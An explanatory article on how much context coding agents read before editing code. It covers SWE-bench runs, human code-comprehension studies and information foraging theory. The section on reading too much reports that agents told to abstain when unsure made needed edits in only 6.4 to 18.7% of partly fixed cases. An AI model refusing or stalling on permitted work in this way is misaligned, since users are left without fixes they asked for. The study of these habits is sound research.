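# Do coding agents gather enough context before they edit code?

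## What does it mean for a coding agent to act too early?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself. A person gives it a task, usually a bug report or a feature request. The model then searches the project's files, reads some of them, runs programs, changes code and submits the result. In most setups, the model itself decides when to stop reading and start editing. If it starts too early, it changes code it does not yet understand, but waiting too long wastes time and money on files that make no difference.

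The model only produces text. The harness, the software that connects the model to the project, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its own instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds on a single task, and it ends when the model replies without a tool request.

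Beyond the task text and what it remembers from training, a model learns about a project only through tool calls. Its context is the information in its input when it chooses its next action. Context is limited because every model has a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that it can process in one call, and harnesses discard material to stay below that limit. Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness of the same name that reduces every tool output older than the last five to a single line. An agent that read a file twenty steps ago may therefore no longer have it in context.

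The harness also keeps a log, called the trajectory. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) defines it as the sequence of an agent's actions (file reads, searches, edits, test runs) and the environment's responses, such as test results and error messages. A trajectory shows what an agent looked at and in what order, but a researcher has to infer how the model interpreted it.

One event in the trajectory matters more than the rest here: the first edit, meaning the first change to the project's existing source code. Agents often create files before that point, typically small scripts that reproduce the bug, and those do not count. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a system that interrupts agents at exactly this moment, draws the line mechanically. It fixes the list of source files before the run begins and waits for the first file-editor request that targets one of them. (A change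 that an agent makes through a shell command would slip past this rule.)

### Scoring a run

Much of the research on coding agents uses one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests that developers addressed in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent gets the text of the report and the project's code, but not the tests used to evaluate its patch, the set of code changes it submits. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards. The others passed both before and after the fix, and are used to check that the patch doesn't break anything unrelated. An agent resolves a task if its patch passes both groups of tests, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

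The reference patch, which many papers call the "gold patch", is the change that the project's own developers accepted. An agent's patch does not have to resemble it.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are smaller and more clearly described than ordinary programming work. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks from the older, larger SWE-bench benchmark, and discarded those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. According to the research group Epoch AI, an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the remaining tasks in under an hour. An agent that does well on SWE-bench Verified has shown that it can make small, well-described changes to Python code, but most programming jobs require more than that.

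### A one-line fix, attempted twice

One of these tasks, django-15863, concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's `floatformat` filter prints a number with a chosen number of decimal places. Zíma, in *Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers*, reported that the filter printed long numbers incorrectly. For example, it printed 42.12345678901234567890 to 20 places as 42.12345678901234400000. Python's `Decimal` type stores such digits exactly, but the filter was converting the value to an ordinary floating-point number, which keeps only about 17 digits. Zíma's report had already identified this conversion as the cause.

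Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on this task. Both used the SWE-agent harness, one with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and the other with OpenAI's much older GPT-4. The runs took 37 and 36 steps, respectively. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single clean edit, checked the result several times and resolved the task. GPT-4 also found the correct file, but then edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran Django's test suite, and failed.

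The pair only partly supports the idea that agents should read more before they edit. A syntax error is a failure to write valid Python through an editing tool, and more reading might not have prevented it. The SWE-agent editor that Yang and colleagues describe checks each edit for such errors, rejects invalid ones and asks the model to try again, so many of GPT-4's edits probably never reached the file. Mehtiyev and Assunção also warn that differences between editing tools may have influenced the behavior they recorded, and they had only one run per agent and task. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4 spent 36 steps without looking at test results, even though it could have run the test suite and the results bore directly on the edit.

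The reference patch caused new crashes. Lahuta, in *floatformat() crashes on "0.00"*, reported that the filter now crashed on some zeros, and Django's maintainers traced the problem to the patch and fixed it. Issaris (2023), in *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"*, then found another crash and traced it to the same patch. To round a number, the filter first calculates how many digits of precision it needs by adding the number of requested decimal places, the number of digits before the decimal point, and one. Python stores 0.0000 as the single digit 0 with an exponent of −4, so the filter counted 1 − 4 = −3 digits before the point. With two decimal places requested, the total came to 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and Python does not accept a precision of zero.

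Django's maintainers classed both crashes as serious enough to block a release. But the benchmark's tests cannot cover either crash, because the reference patch passes them by construction. An agent that submitted the same change would have been counted as resolving the task.

### Finding the code and knowing enough to change it

*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) distinguishes the context an agent needs to "find" the code it should change from the context it needs to "act", meaning to edit that code correctly. Discussions of context often conflate the two. In django-15863, the bug report contained nearly all the information needed to find the code, and both models reached the right file. The errors, in GPT-4's run and later in Django itself, all came from not knowing enough to make the edit correctly.

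This happens with more than one bug. Mehtiyev and Assunção selected 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents resolved, though each reference patch changes at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. One task comes from matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's dots per inch internally on high-resolution screens and keeps the original value in a separate attribute. When a user saved a figure and loaded it again, matplotlib loaded the doubled value and doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line reference patch restores the original value when the figure is saved. Over 61 steps, the agent correctly identified the doubling as the problem and then changed four display files to prevent it.

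That agent may have read enough. It may well have had the saving code in its context and misjudged where the fix belonged. Reading more helps only when the agent lacks information that it could find by reading.

An agent that edits too early may not have read enough of the code itself, including parts of the function that the edit does not touch, such as the precision calculation in `floatformat`. It may also not have seen the function's callers elsewhere in the project, which may depend on behavior the edit removes. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit can look right to someone who has inspected only the target function, even though seeing a caller, a related implementation or a test would change that judgment. Existing tests also record behavior that the project's developers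 have promised to keep.

Project conventions and the user's intent are harder to find, because they may not be written down where the agent is editing. OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench involving scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that one function accepted a `copy` setting but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent could make the setting work or delete it, but the maintainers kept it and added a warning that it was unused and would be removed two versions later. To pass the hidden test, an agent had to reproduce that warning word for word. It could not have found the wording by searching the code, because the maintainers had settled it in a discussion the agent could not see.

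### Too early by what standard?

An agent acts prematurely when it makes an edit before reading available information that is worth the effort of gathering. Xu and colleagues use a similar term, "premature commitment", for an edit or submission that an agent makes before examining the relevant evidence. The definition here mainly adds the condition that the information be worth the effort. Without that condition, nearly every edit would be premature, since a large project always has one more file that might matter.

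"Available" excludes cases like the scikit-learn warning. "Worth its cost" depends on how likely the information is to change the edit, how much harm a wrong edit would do, and how much effort it takes to look, all judged from what the agent could tell at the time. There is a decent case that Django's own fix was premature, because the calculation that crashed was in the same function and trying the filter on a zero takes one command. But few people think of testing "0.0000" until it has caused a crash, and hindsight makes the check look more obvious than it was. Such cases will stay arguable because the value of unread information is always an estimate.

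The outcome of a single run doesn't reliably show whether an agent edited too early, because an agent can fail after gathering enough context or pass after reading almost no code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference patch, or details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Given a fragment of one Django task, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and supplied the exact new condition. A model that remembers an old public fix hardly needs to read the code, but that memory wouldn't help it in a company's private codebase.

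A careful agent can also fail because a task's tests or description are flawed. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A working solution that uses any other name crashes on import. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of SWE-bench Verified, and they may include some of the 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Some of this noise averages out across hundreds of runs, so resolve rates can still provide some evidence about agents' habits, but they cannot show whether a particular edit came too early.

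A more serious objection is that edits are reversible. An agent that works on its own copy of a project can change a line, run the tests and undo the change, and sometimes it learns with less effort this way than by reading. When a failed attempt wastes almost no effort, little reading is worth doing beforehand, and an early edit is not premature. But this works only if the agent can notice its mistakes. The tests that came with Django's fix did not catch the crash on zeros, and to find mistakes of that kind the agent has to know what to check.

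### Reading too much

The opposite error is to read more than is useful for the task. Whether agents gather enough context depends on both errors, and correcting one can easily cause the other.

Yang and colleagues found over-reading when they designed SWE-agent's search tool. One version showed search hits one at a time, as a text editor does. GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through every hit, which could use up its budget or its context window, and it resolved 12.0% of 300 tasks. It resolved 15.7% with no special search tool and 18.0% with a tool that returned a short list of hits. Showing the model whole files instead of 100 lines at a time also cut the resolve rate, from 18.0% to 12.7%. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and the budget was $4 a task, so the losses may not be the same size for current agents. But Sam-Bodden writes in 2026 that most of a coding agent's reading is still wasted, even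 now that a context window can hold an entire repository.

Advice to agents tends to ask them both to limit their reading and to read thoroughly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tells them to read each file or region only once per session, but also to trace all relevant data types, branches and call sites before making any edit. Both instructions are sensible, but the second is hard to follow because an agent often has to read a call site to learn whether it is relevant.

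Making agents more cautious can also stop them from making edits that are needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents bug reports about code that already contained the fix, and they made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling them to either abstain or fix the bug, depending on the situation, reduced those edits and did not worsen results on code that contained none of the fix. But with the same instruction, when the code was only partly fixed and still needed work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an edit in only 18.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 6.4%.

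## How do human developers explore code before they change it?

Human programmers also have to choose between reading more and starting to edit, and researchers have watched them do so since the 1980s. In most of these studies, researchers give a few people an unfamiliar program and a change to make, record what they look at, and often ask them to think aloud. Samples of five or twelve people are too small to establish which habits work best, but the recordings show in detail how people decide which code is relevant and when to stop looking.

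### Reading everything, or only what seems necessary

In *Mental models and software maintenance* (1987), Littman, Pinto and colleagues filmed experienced programmers as they extended a personnel database program. Some used a "systematic" strategy, in which they traced how data moved through the program and understood how it behaved as a whole before changing anything. Others read "as needed", finding the part that had to change and studying only that. The systematic readers made the change more successfully. The researchers argued that broad reading had helped them notice how parts of the program affected one another.

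Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, saw no systematic reading. They gave twelve experienced programmers a 636-line Pascal program that formats text and asked each to make one of four changes. Participants had to request every piece of code or documentation separately, so the researchers knew what each person had looked at. On average, people looked at a fifth of the program's procedures (its named blocks of code) and less than a third of its lines. Nobody read more than about half. Participants never came across about a quarter of the procedures, even as a name in other code.

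Participants relied heavily on names to find code. One participant found a procedure called `putfoot`, which prints page footers, and correctly guessed that there was also a `puthead`. Participants studied the code they had to change most closely. They read code that interacted with it only if they noticed the interaction and thought they needed to understand it. This saves a lot of reading, but nobody can judge the importance of an interaction they haven't noticed. The participants did well overall but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson thought most of these would have become obvious once someone ran the changed program, which the experiment did not allow.

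They attributed the disagreement with Littman and colleagues to program size. The program in the earlier study had only about 200 lines, and reading everything becomes impractical as programs grow. That is surely right for large programs, but the program these experts changed had only 636 lines. They finished their changes in 28 minutes on average, and they seem to have skipped code that they could have read.

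### Is it really a matter of size?

In *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas tested the size argument on a longer program. They asked 38 computer science students to remove ISBN numbers from a 3,600-line Java system for running a library, and then to add borrowers' e-mail addresses. The students chose their own approach. Twenty-two first got an overview by reading the documentation, reading code or running the program, and the other 16 started on the changes right away.

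The results suggest that overview reading can work in larger programs too. Of the students who read for an overview first, 73% got both changes right, compared with 50% of those who started right away. The median total times were close, at 112 minutes for the overview group and 107 for the others. A developer needs to build an overview only once and can reuse it for later changes. The overview group took longer over the first change (53 minutes against 39) but less time over the second (59 against 70).

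The difference in correctness, 16 of 22 students against 8 of 16, could easily be chance. The students also weren't assigned to a strategy, so those who read first may have been more careful in other ways. The time pattern is even weaker evidence, because it varied with how the researchers recorded the students' thoughts, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

The definition of "systematic" had also become much less strict. Littman and colleagues used the word for people who traced data through the program. Karahasanović and colleagues later applied it to anyone who spent over a minute per visit on most of the classes (units of Java code) they opened early on. Some of Koenemann and Robertson's experts, who began with a general description of the program and then looked for the code that prints headers, might well have counted as systematic by the later definition.

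The studies disagree less than their different terms suggest. People mostly don't read a whole program if it is longer than a few hundred lines, and Karahasanović and colleagues could cite only one recorded case of systematic reading in a large program. But a short overview probably still helps when a program is too long to read in full.

### What good investigators do in a large program

In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy (2004) deliberately chose a program too large to read in the time available. Their five participants worked on jEdit, a text editor with about 65,000 lines of Java. jEdit regularly saves backup copies of open files, and the task was to add a checkbox that turns this off. The researchers' own solution took about 65 lines in six files. They told participants which two classes to start from, then gave them an hour to investigate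 without editing anything and two more hours to make the change.

Two of the five developers produced very good solutions in just over half of the two hours. Two failed, and one produced a working but poorly made solution. None of the five could edit during the first hour, so an early first edit can't explain the failures, but they differed in how they used that hour.

The two successful developers looked at more methods (the named blocks of code inside a class) than the two who failed. They usually reached them by searching for a name or following a reference from one piece of code to another, while the two who failed scrolled and browsed more. The successful developers also wrote plans that named the methods they would change. One changed nothing outside the plan, and the other changed one extra method but later restored it. One developer who failed also wrote a plan, but its ten steps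 listed things to find out and named no methods.

A developer can also have the right code on screen without noticing that it matters. The change depended on the method `propertiesChanged`, which responds when a user alters jEdit's settings. One of the developers who failed scrolled to it, paused with the word "Autosave" visible, and then moved on. Robillard and colleagues suspect that people notice relevant code only when they are looking for it. This one incident is their only evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that a person or a model understood a file just because they opened it.

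Both developers who failed tried to put the whole change into one method, although jEdit's design called for changes in several places. Robillard and colleagues think the two developers were working in the part of the code they understood best. One necessary step took a single line of code but was not in the written requirements. To find it, a developer had to understand how jEdit records whether a file has unsaved changes.

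Robillard and colleagues call the successful approach "methodical" and use "systematic" only for reading a program line by line, which they do not recommend. A methodical developer has a particular question in mind, follows the structure of the code to answer it, and writes down the findings. Of the approaches in these studies, this is the most plausible replacement for systematic reading in a large codebase.

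The study covered only five people, all students or recent graduates, and the two who failed were also the least experienced. Good investigation may have caused the good results, or skilled programmers may simply be good at both investigating and coding. Later authors have sometimes relied on the study too heavily. *To Fix or to Learn* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) cites it as suggesting that methodical exploration can halve coding time, but that figure is based on just two fast developers.

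### Most searches fail

Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) looked more closely at how developers search in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*. They picked the ten most experienced Java programmers from a group of 31. The programmers had 70 minutes to fix three bugs and add two features in Paint, a drawing program with nine classes, about 500 lines and no comments. They could each earn $10 per task, and an arithmetic problem interrupted them about every three minutes.

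Even in a program this small, 88% of searches led to nothing that the developer later used, and developers spent an average of 25 minutes inspecting irrelevant code. One bug left the canvas only partly painted after a user resized the window. Eight of the nine developers who tried to fix it searched for a method with "paint" in its name and arrived at `paintComponent`, which was unrelated to the bug. For another bug, half of the developers first opened a class called `PencilPaint`, when the relevant code was in the generically named `PaintWindow`. They were following misleading information scent, which is foraging theorists' term for the cues a searcher uses to guess what lies behind a name or a link.

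When a search succeeded, developers moved from the code they had found to the code that used it and the code it relied on. Ko and colleagues call this "relating", and each developer followed about 65 such connections over the session. Developers also had to keep track of what they had found, which the researchers call "collecting", and they mostly did so by leaving files open at the right line. This worked badly, and developers who returned to a task needed a minute on average to find their place again. The mechanics of getting from one piece of code to another took 35% of their uninterrupted working time.

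The missing comments and narrow screens of the time probably made things worse. But professionals using their own tools also have trouble searching. *A Field Study of How Developers Locate Features in Source Code* (2016) draws on about a month of activity logs from 67 professional developers and on search logs from nearly 600 users of a code-search tool. One of its conclusions is that developers need help writing better queries.

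### What developers are trying to find out

A search can also fail because the developer needs to know something that no single file contains. In *Asking and answering questions during a programming change task*, Sillito, Murphy and De Volder catalogued 44 kinds of question that programmers ask about a codebase as they change it. They sorted the questions into four groups by the kind and amount of information an answer requires, according to *Paper Reading* (2022), a set of notes on their article.

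Django's `floatformat` filter, which the one-line fix described earlier changed, can illustrate all four groups of questions. The first group is about finding a starting point, such as the function that rounds the number. The second is about what connects directly to that point, such as the code that calls the function. The third is about how several connected pieces work together, such as how the filter gets from a number's digits and exponent to the precision it asks for. The fourth is about how whole clusters of code relate to each other, such as what else in Django would behave differently after a change. The bug report had already identified the function that does the rounding, but the crashes on zeros came from an incomplete understanding of how the filter arrives at the precision.

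Developers ask many of these questions. *Live Programming and Software Evolution* (2019) repeats part of the study with a tool that lets developers work on a program while it runs. Over 17 sessions, developers asked 1,161 questions, or about 68 per session, and eight kinds were new to the catalogue. In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 developers at work in a large software company and sorted what they wanted to know into 21 types. The developers could not always get the information they wanted, and the researchers recorded what had stopped them.

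LaToza and Myers singled out what they call reachability questions. To answer one, a developer has to look for a particular kind of statement along the paths that a program can take as it runs. For example, if a user clicks "Delete Lines" and the wrong text disappears, the developer might ask which code that runs after the click could have changed that text. A text search finds places where a word occurs, but it does not show which of those places the program can reach from the click, or in what order.

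### How much time does understanding take?

Papers on programming often say that developers spend more than half their time understanding code, usually citing a 2017 field study by Xia and colleagues. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) cite it for that figure, and give a range of 52 to 70% across several earlier works. One of those works is a laboratory experiment by Koenemann and Robertson in which people spent between 15 and 44 minutes on an assigned change, so it doesn't show how developers divide their working day.

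The percentage also depends on what counts as understanding. Ko's ten developers spent about a fifth of their uninterrupted time reading code, a quarter searching and following connections, and 6% reading documentation. Understanding took roughly half their time if all of these count, but only about a fifth if just reading code does. They spent the rest editing code (about a fifth of the total), testing and switching between windows.

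None of these figures measures how much of the understanding happened before the first edit. In Ko and colleagues' recordings, developers moved back and forth between searching, reading and editing throughout a task. Some edits are a way of exploring, such as adding a line that prints a value just to see what the program is doing. Ko and colleagues criticize some experiments, including Robillard's, for ruling this out by forcing people to finish reading before they edit.

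### Fixing and learning

People may also read less than they should because they want to get the job done. John Carroll, who studied how people learn to use software, called this "production bias". Users see learning as a distraction from their task, so they do as little of it as they can. Developers are in much the same position with code. A field study by Roehm and colleagues, quoted by Piorkowski and colleagues, found that developers prefer strategies that "avoid comprehension" wherever they can.

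Piorkowski and colleagues tested how this pull affects exploration. They gave 11 computer science students the same bug report for jEdit, which had nearly 99,000 lines of code. The bug concerned the deletion of "folded" text, which the editor has collapsed out of view. Six students had to fix the bug, and the other five had to learn enough about it to help a new team member fix it. Both groups therefore needed the same information, and the learners could also edit the code if they wanted to. Everyone worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then watched the recording of their screen and explained each decision about where to look next.

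The groups looked for similar kinds of information, with no statistically significant difference, but they searched for it differently. The learners tended to make their decisions in the project's file tree and in search results, both of which show how the parts of a program fit together. Piorkowski and colleagues compare these to a book's table of contents. The fixers more often worked from a stack trace, the list of code locations that a program prints when it hits an error. A stack trace is more like an index, since it leads straight to a line but shows little of what surrounds it. One fixer, "in a hurry", wanted to do "as little of that really high level architectural stuff" as possible.

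The learners also paid more attention to the running program. About 45% of their decisions followed up on something in the program's output, such as a menu label or an error, compared with 28% for the fixers. Several learners began by reproducing the bug. Only one fixer took cues from running jEdit, and the other output cues that fixers followed came mainly from stack traces and lists of variables. The fixers relied more on what they had seen in the source code, which guided 21% of their decisions, compared with 8% for the learners.

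Learners said they had found what they wanted in 4 of the 9 decisions where they switched to a different type of cue, but in only 1 of the 17 where they kept following the same type. Switching made no significant difference for fixers, who reported success in 1 of 12 decisions when they switched and 5 of 23 when they didn't. Overall, participants reported success in 11 of 61 decisions, which is consistent with the high failure rate that Ko and colleagues found in a far smaller program.

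Piorkowski and colleagues' experiment shows that a small difference in the assignment can change how people explore the same code in search of the same information. It involved 11 students and one bug, so the percentages could easily shift in a larger study. It also examined where people looked, not how good their fixes were, so it doesn't show that production bias leads to bad changes.

The bias may even be sensible when speed matters more than quality. One of Koenemann and Robertson's experts assumed that "my employer wants me to do it right and not fast", and asked for an overview of the program. If the employer had wanted the work done fast, the expert would have guessed where the headers were and tried "to dive right in".

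### Stopping too soon

According to Ko and colleagues, developers search for, relate and collect information until they believe they have enough to make the change, and then they start to implement it. If they run into problems, they go back to searching. A developer who wrongly believes they have enough information therefore finds out only if something goes visibly wrong.

Koenemann and Robertson saw people stop exploring even earlier. Participants who had to center headers and footers began writing as soon as they reached the code they had to change, and looked up details such as variable declarations as they went. In Sam-Bodden's terms, they stopped when they had enough context to find the code, and later collected some of the context they needed to act on it.

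A wrong hypothesis does little harm if it only sends a developer to the wrong file. In Paint, developers wasted time on `paintComponent` and `PencilPaint`, but they still finished an average of 3.4 of the five tasks. Editing code based on a guess does more harm. *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task in Pharo Language* (2014) describes participants who changed code based on assumptions. Pharo does not require programmers to declare what type of data a variable holds, so the participants had less information in the code to check their guesses against.

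In the library experiment, for example, several students treated the removal of ISBN numbers as a text search, finding every mention and deleting it. But one mention was part of a condition that let users look up a book by title, author or ISBN, and 15 of the 38 students broke the program by removing too much or too little of that condition. Getting an overview first helped only a little, since 8 of the 22 students who did so made the mistake, compared with 7 of the 16 who did not. To avoid it, students had to read those lines closely and work out what they did.

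Another common mistake, unrelated to missing information, was leaving some ISBN labels in the code. Of the 38 students, 22 did this, although the instructions said to remove every reference. One wrote that removing more than the visible ones would be "too much work". The leftover labels did no harm to the running program, so no test of its behavior would have caught them.

None of the developers in these studies had a modern development environment or an AI assistant. The developers in Ko's study used a 2004 version of the Eclipse code editor on a screen 1,024 pixels wide. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a review of the field, calls for studies of programmers who use current tools and practices.

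Qiao and colleagues had 15 graduate students add features to a web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and then with it. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but they did not understand the code any better. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since everyone used Copilot second. After writing code, the students who understood the application best went back to look at code about 4.7 times as often as the others, so they did at least part of their reading after they had begun to edit.

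## How does information foraging theory explain when people keep looking?

Developers stop looking when they believe they know enough. Until then, they keep deciding whether another file is worth opening. Information foraging theory treats each decision as a trade-off between what a person expects to learn and the effort of learning it. In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) took the theory's mathematics from optimal foraging theory, which biologists use to predict how animals look for food.

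People usually search for information as part of another task, such as writing a paper or planning for retirement. Pirolli and Card argue that a document's value depends on that task. A source file that is essential for one edit can be useless for the next. The theory's equations give the best strategy, but people may fall short of it. The theory doesn't assume that they have perfect information or always choose well.

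### Searchers, places and scent

*How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) translated the theory into programming terms. The programmer is the "predator", and the "prey" is whatever the programmer needs to know to fix the bug. An information patch is a place that may contain the prey, such as a method, a class or a page of documentation. (It is unrelated to the code patch that a developer submits.) Links connect these places. For example, in the Eclipse editor, a programmer can click on a method call to open that method's definition. Piorkowski and colleagues define the cost of a link as the time it takes to get from one information patch to another.

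A cue is something a programmer can see, such as a method name, a comment or an error message. Scent is the programmer's estimate of how likely that cue is to lead to the goal, and it can be wrong. In Ko and colleagues' study of the Paint program, the class name `PencilPaint` was a cue, and the developers' expectation of finding the bug there was the scent.

At any moment, a searcher can keep reading in the same place, follow a link to another place, or change the environment to make searching easier. Foraging theorists call the third option "enrichment". *A theory of how developers seek information* (Henley, 2021) gives bookmarks and text searches as examples. A text search creates a new information patch, the list of results. *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2013) found that nine professional developers spent half their time foraging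 and used enrichment more than the researchers had expected.

The best choice has the highest ratio of value to cost, v/c. Searchers rarely know either in advance, so according to Henley they choose the option with the highest ratio of expected value to expected cost, E(v)/E(c).

### When to leave a file

The theory also covers how long to stay in one place. Over a long search, a person gains information at the rate

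R = G / (T_B + T_W)

where G is the total value of the information gained, T_B is the time spent moving between information patches, and T_W is the time spent within them. Pirolli and Card adapted this from Holling's disc equation, which biologists use to calculate how fast an animal takes in energy.

Most places yield less the longer a searcher stays. The biologist Eric Charnov modeled when a forager should move on, and *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) dates the model to 1973. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, a forager gets the highest overall rate of gain by leaving each place when its current rate drops to the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

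Suppose a developer collects useful facts about a program from modules that are all alike. Each module yields a total of 4 facts after one minute, 6 after two, 7 after three and 7.5 after four. The table gives the developer's overall rate for two travel times.

| Minutes in each module | Facts from each module | Facts per minute if the next module is 2 minutes away | Facts per minute if it is half a minute away |
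|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |

The developer should spend less time in each module when the next one is quicker to reach. If the next module is two minutes away, the developer should leave after two minutes, having gained 6 facts in 4 minutes including travel. A third minute would add only one fact, while moving on yields an average of 1.5 facts per minute. If the next module is half a minute away, the developer should leave after one minute, because a second minute would add only two facts, while moving on yields an average of 2.67 per minute.

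Better organization can shorten visits too. Pirolli and Card studied Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large document collection into clusters and listed the titles in each. The titles were in no useful order, so users found relevant ones at a steady rate and had no reason to leave a cluster partway through. If the program had listed the most relevant titles first, that rate would have fallen as users read down the list, and they would have done best to leave earlier. With SWE-agent's early search tool, GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through every hit instead of stopping early.

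A related rule covers which items to pursue. A searcher ranks items by profitability, which is the expected gain divided by the time an item takes to handle, and skips any item whose profitability is below the average rate of gain from pursuing only the better ones. How often the poor items turn up doesn't matter. Pirolli and Card use the example of junk mail, which a person with better things to do should ignore however much of it arrives. Likewise, a developer who can average 1.5 facts a minute from good search hits should skip a hit that would take a minute to read and yield one fact.

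### What the searcher would have to know

The theorem assumes far more knowledge than a real searcher has. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* lists the assumptions of the basic model. The forager comes across patches at random, each type of patch has a fixed curve of gains, and the forager has complete information. The forager also decides when to leave a patch regardless of what it finds there, whereas a programmer who finds something surprising in a file should take it into account when deciding whether to move on.

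Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008) point out that the theorem gives the best solution only once the forager has learned how its prey is distributed. Eliassen (2009) asks how a forager could know its habitat's average rate, or even measure its own rate when food arrives at random. A developer who has just opened an unfamiliar project has the same problem, because they have to read several modules to learn what a typical one offers.

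Reading early in a task therefore also shows the developer what the rest of the project is like. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* extends the theorem to count the value of learning separately from immediate reward. On that view, it can make sense to read more at the start than the first few files seem to justify.

In the laboratory, Zalabak (2026) found that people use information about other options when they decide whether to leave the current one, and that more goal-directed people do this more.

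### Predicting where programmers go

Most tests of the theory on programmers have concerned scent and links. *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers* (Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues, 2008) adapts a model of how people browse websites to predict which parts of a program people will visit, given a bug report. The adapted model is called PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent).

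PFIS first maps the links in the code, such as those from a class to its methods and from a method to the methods it calls. It then collects the words near each link as cues and splits compound names into their parts, so `getSafeXMLFeedURL` becomes "get safe xml feed url".

Next, PFIS gives each link a scent score by comparing its cues with the bug report. Each word's weight is its relative frequency in one text multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every text has a weight of log(1) = 0, because it cannot help anyone choose between links. The score, called cosine similarity, is high when the cues and the bug report share heavily weighted words.

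PFIS then converts the scores into probabilities. If a method has two outgoing links that score 0.6 and 0.2, the model predicts that 75% of programmers will follow the one and 25% the other. Finally, it simulates many programmers moving through the code from a given starting point, by repeating the calculation

A(t) = α × PS × A(t − 1) + E

Here A(t) is a list of how much activity has reached each part of the program after t steps, PS is the table of link probabilities, and E marks the starting point. α controls how much activity moves on at each step, and the researchers set it to 1. After 100 steps, the values in A(t) had settled and represented the relative chance that a programmer would visit each part.

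Lawrance and colleagues gave 12 professional programmers from IBM two tasks in RSSOwl, a news reader with 193 class files and about 80,000 lines of code. One was a bug that garbled special characters in headlines, and the other was a request for a feature that automatically removes old news items. The researchers compared PFIS with a model that used only words, a model that used only links, and the combined choices of the other programmers. The table gives the average correlation between each prediction and how often a programmer visited each class, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank order and 0 is none.

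| Prediction based on | Bug | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Links only | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PFIS (words and links) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| The other programmers combined | 0.33 | 0.21 |

All of these correlations are low. But even the other programmers' combined choices reached only 0.33, so people evidently took quite different routes through the same code. PFIS predicted a programmer's visits better than a single colleague's visits did, but on the missing feature it did no better than either of the simpler models.

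PFIS predicted moves between particular classes better on the bug than on the missing feature. It marked 1,162 of the 37,056 possible moves as likely, about 3%. These included 42 of the 61 moves that programmers made more than once on the bug, and 33 of 103 on the missing feature. Some of the moves it missed were to classes that programmers had just written. Programmers also often went back to a class they had just left, which PFIS does not model.

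It isn't clear how much of this success came from scent. For the bug, the predicted number of moves between classes had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual number, but the links-only model reached 0.48. Scent did help to narrow down the possible moves. The code had direct links for 3,612 moves, including 54 of the 61 that programmers repeated. PFIS removed two-thirds of the 3,612, including 12 of the 54.

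In 2013, Lawrance and colleagues reported a finer test, in which the PFIS model had to rank the places a programmer might go next. They reused the earlier sessions, except for a pilot and one with an unreadable recording, so the results from the remaining ten programmers are not an independent replication. PFIS predicted better than a simple comparison of the bug report with each class on the bug task, but worse on the missing-feature task. On the bug task, PFIS had to list about a fifth of the possible places to have a 90% chance of including the programmer's next stop.

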